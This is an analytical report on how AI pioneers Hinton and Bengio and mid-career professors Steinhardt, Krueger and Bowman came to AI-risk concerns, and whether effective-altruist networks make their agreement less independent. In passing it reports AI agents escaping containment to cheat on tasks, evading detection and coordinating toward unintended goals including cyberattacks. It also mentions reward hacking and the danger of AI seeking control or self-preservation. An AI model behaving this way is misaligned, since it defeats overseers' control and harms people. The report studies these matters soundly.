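# How deep-learning pioneers and mid-career professors came to AI safety, and whether their agreement is independent evidence

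## Who are the two groups, and why does it matter how they arrived?

AI safety is research and advocacy meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems. This report mainly concerns catastrophic harm from advanced ones. Some of the field's best-known figures are university researchers who took it up at very different ages. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped invent the methods behind modern AI, began warning the public in 2023, after decades in the field. Jacob Steinhardt, David Krueger and Sam Bowman turned to AI safety as students or early in their faculty careers. Outsiders disagree about whether scientists came to worry by studying their own systems or whether the worry spread to them from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good.

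Defenders of AI safety point to eminent names. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) lists Hinton and Bengio as "independent researchers" who gave up their ordinary work to raise the alarm. Alexander was answering the charge that AI companies talk up the danger to lift their share prices or to win rules that shut out rivals, so "independent" there means free of company ties. That fits Bengio better than Hinton, who worked at Google until 2023. Other people use the same two names to show that the worry is not confined to an eccentric subculture. *Doom, Inc* (Brownell, 2023) reports that Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who runs the advocacy group AI Governance and Safety Canada, said of the open letters Hinton and Bengio had signed that it was gratifying "to know that we weren't crazy". It also reports that L'Allié had come to AI risk through books in 2015 and had received US$104,000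 in grants from an EA fund in 2022, so someone with EA backing was treating the two scientists as outside confirmation.

Critics reply that the academics are less of an outside group than they look. Kyunghyun Cho, an AI researcher at New York University, told Brownell that junior faculty moving into the field "probably have been influenced somewhat" by the abundance of EA money. This is milder than the claim that the professors came out of EA. Cho named nobody, and he was describing how money affects the choice of a field and a research topic, which can change without a change in beliefs. Shazeda Ahmed goes further in a talk abstract from Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre. Ahmed treats AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group bound by moral convictions and shared ways of deciding what counts as knowledge, whose members have spread through industry, academia and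 policy organisations. If that is right, a professor who warns about AI may be expressing the community's opinion rather than an outsider's.

The quarrel has since moved into national politics. In November 2025 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argued that public distrust of AI is manufactured (Fortune, 2025). He relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who traces more than $1 billion of spending on AI's existential risk to a small circle of EA donors. By September 2026 the US Defense Department was posting "Americanism, not effective altruism" (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). That same week Hinton addressed a briefing on AI for senators at the Capitol (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). Senators with no training in machine learning have little choice but to rely on experts, so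 they have some reason to ask how those experts formed their opinion.

Campaigners also use prominent names to recruit signatories. In May 2023 Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, emailed Ramón Brena, a retired AI researcher in Mexico, asking him to sign a one-sentence statement on extinction. The subject line was "Invitation to join Hinton, Bengio & Amodei". (Dario Amodei heads the AI company Anthropic.) Brena told Brownell that "something was off about this one", and did not sign. Others presumably signed partly because of the names at the top, which makes their signatures slightly weaker evidence than they appear.

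How these people came to their view affects how much a listener should learn from their agreement. It doesn't directly show whether the risk is real, since people can pick up a true belief from each other or arrive at a false one independently.

### The terms

Deep learning is a way of building AI in which a program made of many layers of simple numerical units adjusts itself to examples. Older methods relied on rules that people wrote by hand. The pioneers in this report are Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun, who worked on deep learning for decades before it succeeded and shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for that work. In 2003, according to TIME, Bengio showed that such a program could pick up the patterns of human language by learning to predict the next word, which is the basis of today's chatbots. The pioneers disagree about the danger, so any count of eminent researchers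 who are worried should also include those who aren't. LeCun says he isn't worried. Richard Sutton, whom Canadians often class with Hinton and Bengio as a founder of AI, also disagrees with them. He turned Bengio down when asked to sign a 2023 letter calling for a pause, and told Brownell that the letters were an effort "to change the Overton window", the range of opinions that pass as respectable.

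Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. The fear about AI is that systems more capable than people will pursue aims that people can no longer correct. Hinton warned in 2026 that AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people". The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the sentence that Brena declined to sign, treats the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The first two names on it are Hinton's and Bengio's.

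Effective altruism dates from 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that many adherents came to think advanced AI might destroy humanity unless someone found a way to keep it obedient to human instructions and values, and took jobs at the leading AI companies to work on the problem. The movement's causes still include malaria nets and farm animals.

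The rationalist community is a circle of people concerned with clear reasoning and, from its start, with AI risk. Its centre is LessWrong, a website created by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California. Well before deep learning took off, Yudkowsky had argued that it is dangerous to assume a superintelligent AI will be friendly. Rationalists and effective altruists share many members and much of their reading. Below, "the networks" means both communities and their forums, programmes and funders.

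Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, is a large funder with roots in EA. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. It has also funded work inside universities. Two people at Stanford received more than $1.5 million to launch an initiative on existential risk, according to Anchorage Daily News' *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023).

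Critics have good evidence for their account of the field's origins. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety to Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and describes EA as a heavy influence on its development. It credits a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, with turning the philosophers' fears into a list of five engineering problems. One was "reward hacking", where a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Steinhardt, then a doctoral student, co-wrote that paper. But only a given professor's biography, not the field's history, can show whether the networks changed that professor's mind.

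### The five people

Hinton and Bengio represent the pioneers who warn about AI here, and Steinhardt, Krueger and Bowman represent the mid-career faculty, professors who finished their doctorates in the mid-2010s or later. In the table, "by" a given year means that the person's public work shows the concern in that year, though it may have begun earlier.

| Person | Doctorate | First documented concern | First public advocacy | Position in late 2026 |
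|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | 1978 | 2023, as a near and serious danger | 2023 | Emeritus professor, University of Toronto |
| Yoshua Bengio | 1991 | 2023, as a near and serious danger | 2023 | Professor, Université de Montréal and Mila |
| Jacob Steinhardt | 2018 | by 2016 | by 2022 | Associate professor, UC Berkeley; head of Transluce |
| David Krueger | early 2020s | by 2018 | by 2023 | Assistant professor, Université de Montréal and Mila; Evitable |
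| Sam Bowman | 2016 | by 2022 | by 2022 | At Anthropic, on leave from New York University |

Mila is an AI research institute in Montreal. Transluce is a non-profit lab that builds tools for inspecting AI systems, and Evitable is a non-profit concerned with AI risk.

The dates mean different things for the two groups. For the pioneers, 2023 is the year each came to treat the danger as serious and close, though either may have heard of it earlier. The professors' dates are based mostly on what they were working on. Steinhardt worked on the 2016 paper, Krueger on a 2018 research agenda for getting AI agents to act as their users intend, and Bowman on an alignment research group at New York University that started in 2022. Working on safety is good evidence of concern about it, but weaker than a signed account of what someone believed and why.

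Official biographies of Steinhardt, Krueger and Bowman say little about how they came to AI safety. SCAI's *Jacob Steinhardt* (2025), a profile from a Singapore conference on AI, lists workshops and reading groups on AI safety that Steinhardt helped to organise, but not when or at whose prompting. Mila's *David Scott Krueger* describes Krueger's aim as reducing the risk of human extinction from AI. It also names Bengio among Krueger's teachers at Montreal, so the two groups have been in contact for years. Bowman's personal home page urges visitors to join Giving What We Can. This is a first-hand tie to EA, and the clearest in the three biographies, but it is a current one and doesn't show whether EA led Bowman to AI safety, AI safety led Bowman to EA, or neither.

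EA began in 2009, three decades after Hinton finished his doctorate and before Steinhardt, Krueger or Bowman had finished theirs. The three younger professors could have encountered it while they were still choosing what to work on, but Hinton and Bengio were already established scientists, heavily invested in the opposite view. This timing makes the critics' story more plausible for the professors than for the pioneers, but doesn't prove it for any of them.

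Much of the published evidence for EA influence consists of contacts with EA, which can't prove that it changed anyone's mind. Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, connects the organisers of a 2026 open letter to EA through forum accounts, past employers, conference talks and political donations. Page Hedley, for instance, has had an account on the EA Forum since 2015 and spoke at an EA conference in 2016. Wang targets advocacy groups, but critics could easily search for similar contacts among professors and would find some. These contacts would show that a professor could have heard the argument. Showing that the networks changed the professor's mind would take further evidence, such as a dated record of their views before and after, or their own account.

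### Three meanings of "independent"

People in this dispute use one word for three different things, and often slide between them.

Sometimes they mean that the field as a whole no longer relies on EA people and money. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, argues from inside the EA movement that AI safety "is becoming a separate movement", with its own programmes for bringing in newcomers, many of whom join because they care about AI and not because of EA. Olvera also points to Coefficient Giving's grants for AI work, so the separation is far from complete. Whether the field still relies on EA is a fair question about institutions, but a listener would learn very little about Hinton or Steinhardt from the answer, because a field can stop relying on its early backers while everyone senior in it still holds the views those backers taught them.

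Independence can also mean that a person reached the belief without the networks. Bengio told TIME that he and Hinton came to much the same conclusion "without talking to each other". That is independence from Hinton, but not necessarily from the networks. Bengio told Brownell that he does not identify as an effective altruist and has no affiliation with the Future of Life Institute or the Center for AI Safety. Yet he has also described a book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell as a turning point in his awareness of existential risk, and the research centre Russell founded at Berkeley has received money from Open Philanthropy. Whether this counts as influence from the networks depends on how broadly influence is defined. Funding the centre does not make Open Philanthropy responsible for the book, and Bengio could read it without joining a movement. Reading it was still prior exposure,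 which means meeting the arguments for AI risk before accepting them. A test of whether someone reached the belief "without the networks" therefore needs to separate exposure from teaching, funding and membership.

The remaining sense concerns whether a person's agreement is evidence that makes the risk more probable than earlier testimony already had. The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable the testimony is if the claim is true than if it is false. Testimony from a researcher who would warn of the risk whatever the facts has a ratio of one, so it should not change a listener's estimate.

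Whether someone came to a belief through the networks is often related to how much their agreement counts as evidence, which is why people confuse the two, but the first doesn't always determine the second. Suppose a student group gives a sceptical professor an essay from LessWrong, and the professor tries for a year to refute its argument with experiments and fails. The professor came to the belief through the networks, but their agreement still counts for a good deal, because a bad argument would probably not have survived the year. Now suppose that two professors who have never heard of EA are both alarmed by the same mistaken news report. The networks influenced neither of them, but the second professor's agreement adds almost no evidence to the first's.

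What follows covers biography first and then evidence, because nobody can weigh a professor's agreement without knowing how the professor came to it. The field's funding matters only where a grant might have shaped a particular person's view. Dates often settle that question, because money that arrived after someone had published an opinion did not produce it.

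## What changed Hinton's and Bengio's minds in 2023?

Hinton and Bengio both changed their minds in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They had watched language models do things they hadn't expected to see for decades, and both brought forward their estimates of when AI would overtake people. Hinton also had a theoretical argument, from his own research on hardware, that digital machines can learn in a way brains can't. Bengio had known the main argument for worrying since about 2019 but had lacked a reason to think it urgent.

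### Hinton's route

The earliest event in Hinton's account involves PaLM, a language model that Google announced in 2022, which could explain why a joke was funny. Information Age's *Geoffrey Hinton realised mankind was history when AI got the joke* reports this as one of two moments that persuaded him. Hinton was still telling the story in June 2026. He said in a podcast interview, excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI understanding*, that getting a joke "had always been a criterion for me" of real understanding. PaLM's success is decent evidence if Hinton wrote that test down beforehand, but weaker if he settled on it afterwards, since people easily find significance in whatever has just surprised them.

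The other moment came out of an engineering problem. Hinton told the journalist Nicholas Thompson in Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* (2024) that at the start of 2023 he was trying to work out how analog computers could run large language models on 30 watts instead of megawatts. An analog computer represents numbers by physical quantities such as voltages, which saves energy but leaves every device slightly different. Settings that suit one device won't quite suit another, so what a network has learned is lost with its hardware. Digital computers use a great deal of energy to keep their numbers exact, but any of them can run a perfect copy of the network. Hinton had assumed for 50 years that making AI more like the brain would make it better, but the analog project showed him that it would mean giving up perfect copies.

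His argument goes as follows:

1. A network's knowledge lies in its connection strengths, the numbers that set how strongly each of its simple units affects the others.
2. Digital hardware stores those numbers exactly, so a company can run many identical copies of one network on different machines.
3. Each copy processes different data and computes how every connection strength should change to reduce its errors. This list of changes is called a gradient.
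4. The copies average their changes and all adopt the result. Every copy has now learned from data that only one of them processed.
5. People can't do this, because no two brains have the same wiring. A teacher has to produce sentences, and a pupil has to work out from the sentences how to change.

Hinton says in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* that copies of an AI model with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits. Bengio gives a figure of 39 bits per second for speech in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, the August 2023 essay that explains his change of mind. A person talking nonstop at that rate would need about 800 years to pass on a trillion bits. Bengio's earlier *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* put human language at only "a few bits per second", and at that rate it would take thousands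 of years.

The comparison is rougher than these numbers make it look, because many of the trillion bits are tiny, overlapping corrections, whereas a sentence can draw on everything the listener already knows. "The dam has burst" takes about a second to say and can make everyone in a valley leave. Copying also doesn't make a system intelligent, since a thousand copies of a network that learns badly will pool bad lessons. The argument became alarming only once it was clear that networks could learn well.

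Hinton called systems such as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, "a new and better form of intelligence", according to WHYY's *4 dangers that most worry AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton*. Sceptics used to object that neural networks need far more data and energy than people do, and he replied that these systems learn new things quickly once trained. He also said that they hold about a thousand times as much knowledge as a person, with far fewer connections, according to Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. His example had about one trillion connections, while the brain has roughly 100 trillion by TIME's figure.

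So far, the argument shows only that AI could become cleverer than people, and it applies equally to a harmless AI. Hinton added a reason to think such an AI could be dangerous at a conference in May 2023, where Brown heard him speak. He expected that someone would eventually give AI systems the ability to set their own subgoals, and gaining more control is a useful subgoal for almost any goal. Other people had made that point long before 2023. Hinton's hardware research changed his estimate of how capable such systems would be and how soon they would arrive, but it added nothing to the point about control.

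Hinton went public in stages. In about March 2023 he began talking to others who were frightened, among them Roger Grosse, a machine learning researcher at Toronto, and they encouraged him to speak out. That month, while still at Google, he gave an interview to CBS News. Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* reports that when asked about the chances of AI wiping out humanity, he replied, "It's not inconceivable. That's all I'll say." At the start of May he announced that he had left Google. The New York Times implied that he had gone to criticise the company, and he corrected it the same day. In a tweet reproduced in Hypebeast's *"Godfather of AI" Resigns From Role At Google* (2023), he said he had left so that he could talk about the dangers without considering the effect on Google, which had "acted very responsibly".

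Hinton's resignation is weaker evidence of his sincerity than admirers often take it to be. He told Thompson that he was 75 and had decided to retire then anyway, and that speaking freely was one of several reasons, so he gave up less than people tend to assume.

### Bengio's route

Bengio's earlier view was recorded at the time, so it doesn't depend on his memory. MIT Technology Review's *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* (2016) introduced an interview with him by saying that people who worry about dangerously intelligent machines misunderstand the state of computer science. A post on a mirror of LessWrong, *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, quoted some of his remarks. He said some people were "grossly overestimating the progress that has been made", and he said of AI that repeatedly improves itself, "It's not how AI is built these days."

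Bengio read a preprint of Stuart Russell's 2019 book on controlling AI. He writes that he understood the argument intellectually but hadn't digested what it meant for him and his career. He thought it good that some people studied AI safety, and went on with his own research. Nearly all his reasons for not worrying depended on his belief that human-level AI was "decades to centuries away". He reasoned that AI that far off would probably work quite differently from current systems, so nobody could yet design safeguards for it. He also expected society to enjoy the benefits of weaker AI long before facing any danger. Once he stopped believing that human-level AI was so far away, he had little reason left to hold these other views.

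Bengio first reacted to ChatGPT by looking for its failures. He found that it sometimes gave incoherent answers, and took them as a sign that it was still far from "system 2" ability, which is slow, deliberate reasoning as opposed to quick intuition. Within a month or two he was increasingly impressed. The best systems had mostly mastered language, which he and many others had not expected. When GPT-4 appeared, he saw clear progress on deliberate reasoning as well.

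Bengio was most unsettled by how little OpenAI had apparently needed to do. He thought it likely that the basic design was unchanged and that the gains came from more computing power and longer training on more or better data. Yet he and several other researchers had published arguments that deliberate reasoning would need ingredients these systems lacked. He had also spent more than two years on a new method of training large networks that might provide such reasoning. If scale alone had produced some of the progress needed for human-level AI, and his method might produce more, his old timetable was badly wrong. He now estimated, with 90% confidence, that human-level AI was 5 to 20 years away, arriving between 2028 and 2043.

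Bengio was therefore persuaded partly by private evidence, his own sense of how well his unfinished research was going. He could judge better than almost anyone whether the gap was closing, but he was judging the prospects of a method he had invented, and inventors tend to be optimistic.

That winter and spring he signed the open letter that called for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4. At that stage he worried at least as much about people misusing AI as about the machines themselves. He realised that anyone could cheaply adapt a harmless chatbot for a malicious purpose, and that the program AutoGPT could turn a chatbot into an agent that pursued goals on the internet. He then read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

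Bengio writes almost as much about his emotions as about the technical arguments. Accepting the conclusion meant asking whether work he was proud of might do enormous harm, and he says he was strongly tempted to dismiss the thought or find a comforting counter-argument. He also writes that he often thought about his 20-month-old grandson. He told TIME that the experience was like believing you had acted well all your life and then hearing that you had been building a bomb. He says that before 2023 he had been "somehow looking the other way".

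### Evidence, argument and willingness to speak

Three sorts of change run together in these accounts, and each deserves a different weight.

| | Hinton | Bengio |
|---|---|---|
| New evidence | PaLM explaining a joke; the range of GPT-4 | ChatGPT's command of language; GPT-4's reasoning |
| New argument | Identical digital copies can pool what they learn | Little that he hadn't met in 2019; later, Hinton's copies argument |
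| New willingness to speak | Encouragement from worried colleagues; retirement | Accepting that his own work might cause harm |

The copies argument belongs under "argument" because the underlying fact was already known. Engineers had been training networks on many machines in parallel for years, and Hinton worked at a company that did it. In 2023 he noticed what this implied. This part of his case depends least on his reputation, because any competent reader can check the steps without trusting his memory or motives.

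The performance of the new systems supports less of the case than it first appears to. Bengio's FAQ shows why. It breaks the risk over the next ten years into four statements:

- A: people will know how to build a superhuman AI that a midsize company can afford.
- B: someone will deliberately give such an AI a catastrophic goal.
- C: someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example with a strong drive to preserve itself.
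- D: existing defences will protect us anyway.

B and C assume that A is true, and D assumes A together with B or C. The risk is then approximately:

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × [1 − P(D)]

The middle bracket is the chance that at least one of B and C happens. As an illustration, suppose B and C each have a probability of 50% and the defences work 80% of the time. The two brackets are then 0.75 and 0.2, so the total risk is 15% of P(A). Someone who raises their estimate of P(A) from 5% to 50% therefore raises their estimate of the total risk from 0.75% to 7.5%.

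ChatGPT and GPT-4 were strong evidence about A. AutoGPT was slight evidence about C, because it showed how readily people turn a chatbot into an agent. Bengio also mentions Chaos-GPT, a joke version that someone had instructed to destroy humanity, and this is slight evidence about B. Almost nothing in early 2023 was evidence about D. The new systems gave both men good reason to think the question was urgent, but much weaker reason to think the outcome would be bad. The rest of their case relied on reasoning that had been available for years.

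### How far to trust the accounts

Both men explained their change of mind after the fact. Bengio's essay came about nine months after ChatGPT, and Hinton's fullest description of the analog project came more than a year after the event. People who have changed their minds tend to remember a neater path than the one they took, but there are a few ways to check these accounts.

The main parts of Hinton's story were in place early. He described the copies argument at the May 2023 conference, two days after the New York Times article appeared, so he didn't invent it later to explain his famous resignation. At about the same time he told Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, that he hadn't been able to sleep for months, which fits his claim that the fear began early in the year. Only his own account indicates whether it began before he started talking to other worried people in March. He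 has also emphasized different reasons at different times. Talking to Thompson in 2024, he gave the analog work as the reason he became scared and left out the joke. In 2026 he called it "a combination of two things" and began with the joke. Both accounts may well be true, but he has probably simplified each time.

Bengio describes his change of forecast differently in his essay and his FAQ. His old estimate is "decades to centuries" in the essay and 20 to 100 years in the FAQ. His new estimate is 5 to 20 years in both, but in the essay it is for human-level AI at 90% confidence, and in the FAQ it is for superhuman AI at 95%. TIME reports that Hinton separately arrived at the same range for AI that outperforms people at all tasks. People choose round ranges like this when they mean "fairly soon, but I don't know", so the exact endpoints and the match between the two men mean little. The direction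 and size of Bengio's change are much more certain, since the old range in his FAQ begins at 20 years, where the new one ends.

Bengio's claim that he and Hinton reached their conclusions separately is plausible for the period up to March 2023, when Bengio first spoke out publicly and Hinton had said very little. But it can't cover everything in the August essay. There Bengio credits a talk that Hinton gave in Cambridge in May for the point that human-level AI would quickly become superhuman, which by then was central to both men's cases. The FAQ also cites Hinton for this argument. In the essay's acknowledgements, Bengio also thanks David Krueger and more than a dozen other people.

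Hinton and Bengio had an interest in resisting the fear, at least at first, which makes it less likely that they caught it from others and found technical reasons for it later. Bengio had built his career and identity on the belief that his research did good, and wishful thinking would have led him to keep that belief. His distress is some evidence that he followed the argument rather than his preferences. But we have only his account of it, and a story of painful awakening can persuade readers even if it isn't quite accurate. He seems aware of this. He says his thinking is probably still subject to cognitive biases, and he opens the essay by denying a BBC headline's claim that he felt "lost" over his life's work.

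Hinton's record is a different reason for caution. In 2016 he said that AI would be much better than clinicians at interpreting medical images by 2021. He told Thompson that this was wrong, partly because medicine is slow to adopt new things and partly because he had overestimated short-term progress. He may be overestimating short-term progress again. He also told Thompson that he is always very happy to hold a belief out of step with what most people think. He was talking about consciousness, but the same temperament kept him working on neural networks when others told him he was on the wrong path, and in 2023 it may have made a startling conclusion more attractive to him. He did not claim certainty. "Nobody really knows what's going to happen", he says in Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Why Geoffrey Hinton is worried about the future of AI*.

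On balance, Hinton's and Bengio's accounts are credible about what changed their minds and roughly when. They are less reliable about how much each consideration mattered, because people are bad at judging that about themselves.

### What they have said since

Hinton's explanation has hardly changed. He cited the jokes and the copies again in the June 2026 interview, and in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture* he describes the same sudden realisation that digital AI has something much better than a brain has. In September 2026 Ma reported that he had repeated the subgoals argument and added that the systems' "main concern is not our well-being". Someone who tells a story often will tell it consistently, so the later versions add little to those of May 2023.

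Hinton has come to think there is less time to prepare. In April 2025 he said that AI had developed even faster than he had expected, according to Nolan (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*. By October 2026 he thought there might be only a year or two left to prepare regulation and safety testing, according to Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese write-up of another podcast. He also had new evidence from his own experience. He had discussed a 30-year-old idea for an algorithm with GPT, which designed the experiment, ran the code and returned results within minutes, when the work would once have taken about a week. In November he told Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, that there is "a significant chance" of AI exterminating humanity.

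He has also begun to support specific policies. In May 2023 he said he had no simple solution to push, and that stopping development might be rational but was naive to expect. In October 2026 he wanted companies to prove that an advanced system is safe before they release it, as drug makers must, and in November he wanted to slow the whole field down. The profile on CEOInterviews reports that he is more optimistic than a year or two earlier about designing AI systems that "care about us".

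Hinton told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*, that he believes current AI systems are already conscious, and he had said something similar to Thompson in 2024. He rarely stresses this belief because, as CEOInterviews quotes him, it "puts people off from the other safety messages". Choosing which beliefs to publicise isn't dishonest, but it means that he selects his public warnings partly for their effect on an audience, and that they leave out a belief many listeners would count against his judgement.

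Hinton's best-known estimate, a 10% to 20% risk of human extinction from AI within the next few decades, has been criticised for a related reason. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called it "not grounded on science". In *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, Constantin (2026) reports Hinton's reply that he wasn't predicting anything specific and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. This is a fair defence of taking precautions, but with it Hinton also concedes part of Huang's point, since neither the copies argument nor the joke produces 10% or any other figure.

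Bengio's argument has changed more, because he has new evidence. In 2023 he wrote about what autonomous systems might do within a few years, and by September 2026 he was writing about things they had done. *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes agents that escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection and coordinated towards goals nobody had given them, including cyberattacks. In *AI Is at a Turning Point* (2026), he called the recent security incidents a real-world preview of losing control. He told AFP in September 2026 that humanity is "losing control", and *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that he now treats autonomous agents as the central threat. LawZero, the non-profit he founded in 2025 to build safer AI, is part of his response.

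The incidents provide evidence about statement C in Bengio's old formula, for which there was very little in 2023. They show that AI agents can pursue goals their makers didn't intend and get past the limits meant to contain them. They don't show that such behaviour would end in catastrophe, and existing defences have so far held in the sense that matters most. The incidents still make Bengio's position easier to defend now than when he adopted it, but they can't explain why he adopted it, because they happened three years later.

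On 13 October 2026, Hinton and Bengio signed an open letter with hundreds of other scientists, asking for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can hack. By then they had long been reading, citing and agreeing with each other, so evidence of two separate judgements has to come mainly from what each of them said and did before May 2023.

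## How did Steinhardt, Krueger and Bowman come to AI safety?

Jacob Steinhardt and David Krueger had been thinking about the dangers of advanced AI for about ten years by the time Hinton and Bengio changed their minds. Sam Bowman had gone public with similar worries a few months earlier. All three have ties to the networks through at least one grant, blog post or pledge. But critics usually make the more specific claim that EA or rationalist groups took an interest in them as students, encouraged them, and so produced the belief they now hold as professors.

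The useful evidence for how someone came to AI safety is about dates and what the person thought at the time. A grant that reached their laboratory years later can't show how they got there. We sort the evidence into three grades. A dated post or a meeting transcript counts as documented at the time. A professor's own story of their student days counts as recalled later, because people tidy such stories in memory. If we know only that someone worked at an organisation or took its money, and we presume they picked up its views there, the link is inferred from affiliation.

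### Jacob Steinhardt

Steinhardt was posting on LessWrong by October 2012, around the time he began his doctorate in AI at Stanford. Steinhardt (2012) argued in *Beyond Bayesians and Frequentists* that frequentist statistics often had better tools than Bayesian reasoning, which many people on the site regarded as the ideal form of thought.

A Bayesian starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the ways the world might be, updates it on evidence, and picks the action with the best average result. A frequentist, in Steinhardt's sense, uses no prior and picks the rule whose worst possible result is least bad. His main example amounts to a game with N doors, one of which hides a trap. Opening the trapped door loses a point, opening any other door wins a point, and walking away scores nothing. A Bayesian who thinks each door is equally likely to be trapped will open one, for an average gain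 of (N − 2)/N points, or 0.98 points with 100 doors. The frequentist walks away, because any door could hide the trap.

Steinhardt recommended Bayesian methods when a good prior exists and strong average performance is enough. He preferred frequentist methods when there is an adversary or a need for guarantees. In rock-paper-scissors, for instance, a player who models the opponent and plays the best reply to that model will lose every round to an opponent who can run the same model.

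Readers soon applied this to AI. One asked whether Bayesian methods were unsuitable for building a safe AI, since preventing a disaster surely requires worst-case guarantees. Another replied that if you count every possible world, there is always one where everybody dies whatever you do, so a rule based only on the worst case can't favor any action over another. A reply that is evidently Steinhardt's accepted the point and promised to sketch a possible design for "FAI", or friendly AI, based on the ideas of Paul Christiano, who was later one of Steinhardt's co-authors on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. So Steinhardt was already thinking about how to make a powerful AI safe, and he was using the community's own vocabulary.

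A commenter also reminded Steinhardt, while he was still a student, that the two of them had argued about the subject at "the July minicamp", probably one of the short rationality workshops that people from LessWrong ran in 2012. On his student home page, Steinhardt described himself as a sixth-year graduate student around the time he finished in 2018, so he seems to have started at Stanford in autumn 2012, a few months after the minicamp.

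These records don't establish that Steinhardt got the concern from LessWrong. He is already taking part in the conversation in the earliest of them, and they contain nothing about how he came to join it. His interest in guarantees may also predate the contact, since in 2011 he had co-written a robotics paper on verifying the behaviour of systems subject to random disturbances. He began the 2012 essay by observing that students of machine learning soon develop strong views on statistics, views "suspiciously similar to those of the people around you". Critics now suspect that academics who agree on AI risk have also picked up their views from the people around them.

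Over the next year or so he moved closer to the people who ran the networks. On 27 October 2013 he joined Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, the director of Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), at a meeting about MIRI's strategy. The other guests were Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell and later led Open Philanthropy, and Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics. MIRI (2014) described all three guests as members of "the effective altruism community", and Steinhardt's own writing from the same winter supports that description of him.

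In Open Philanthropy's transcript *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Karnofsky begins by explaining why he called the meeting. He often talked with Amodei and Steinhardt about things MIRI was doing that struck them as bad strategy, and he wanted to hear MIRI's reasons.

Steinhardt (2014) next criticised EA itself. In *Another critique of effective altruism*, dated 5 January 2014, he objected that the movement relied too much on safe, familiar options. He meant "earning to give", taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary. He suspected that finance and software attracted effective altruists partly because of their clear application processes and dependable promotions. He wanted more effective altruists to consider start-ups or academia, and admitted that as an academic he had an interest in saying so.

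He also accused effective altruists of making confident claims without doing the background reading. The philosopher Peter Singer said in 2009 that $200 could save a life. By 2011 it was clear that this was far too low, and one of GiveWell's later estimates reached $1,600. Finally, Steinhardt thought the movement relied too heavily on numerical estimates, which tend to omit indirect effects such as the contribution of better health to global security. He worried that effective altruists might do less good than ordinary donors and never find out, because their measures left out ways others might outperform them.

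Steinhardt wrote partly as "we", as a member of the effective altruism (EA) movement. AI risk played no part in his argument. He cared about how EA approached charity in general, and he was willing to embarrass its members publicly over it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that he was a student who had adopted a whole set of beliefs from his seniors.

Sixteen days later he advised MIRI again, this time alone with Muehlhauser. According to MIRI, they discussed research directions for friendly AI and how to communicate with other researchers. In MIRI's edited transcript (2014), Steinhardt says that cultural distance and the way MIRI communicated were bigger obstacles than "inferential distance", the number of steps of reasoning that separate a speaker from a listener. People at MIRI tended to blame inferential distance. To make the case for AI safety, Steinhardt would start with the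 harm that badly engineered systems do, add that people rely more and more on autonomous ones, and conclude that somebody needs to find out how to avoid "unacceptable software errors". Muehlhauser replied that he had once drafted a similar pitch, and that some people weren't excited about it.

Steinhardt was certainly talking about how to motivate the problem for others, but the research he went on to do fits the engineering case much better than it fits MIRI's. His home page lists three directions from his doctorate: machine learning systems with provable security against every attack of a defined kind, formal contracts that would let people predict a model's behaviour on unfamiliar data, and algorithms that detect when they lack the resources to search thoroughly and lower their confidence accordingly. People who have never thought about superintelligence could want all of these, and each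 is close to the worst-case guarantees he had defended in 2012. A critic could still say that he was an insider teaching MIRI to sell its fears to engineers, but this research makes that less likely.

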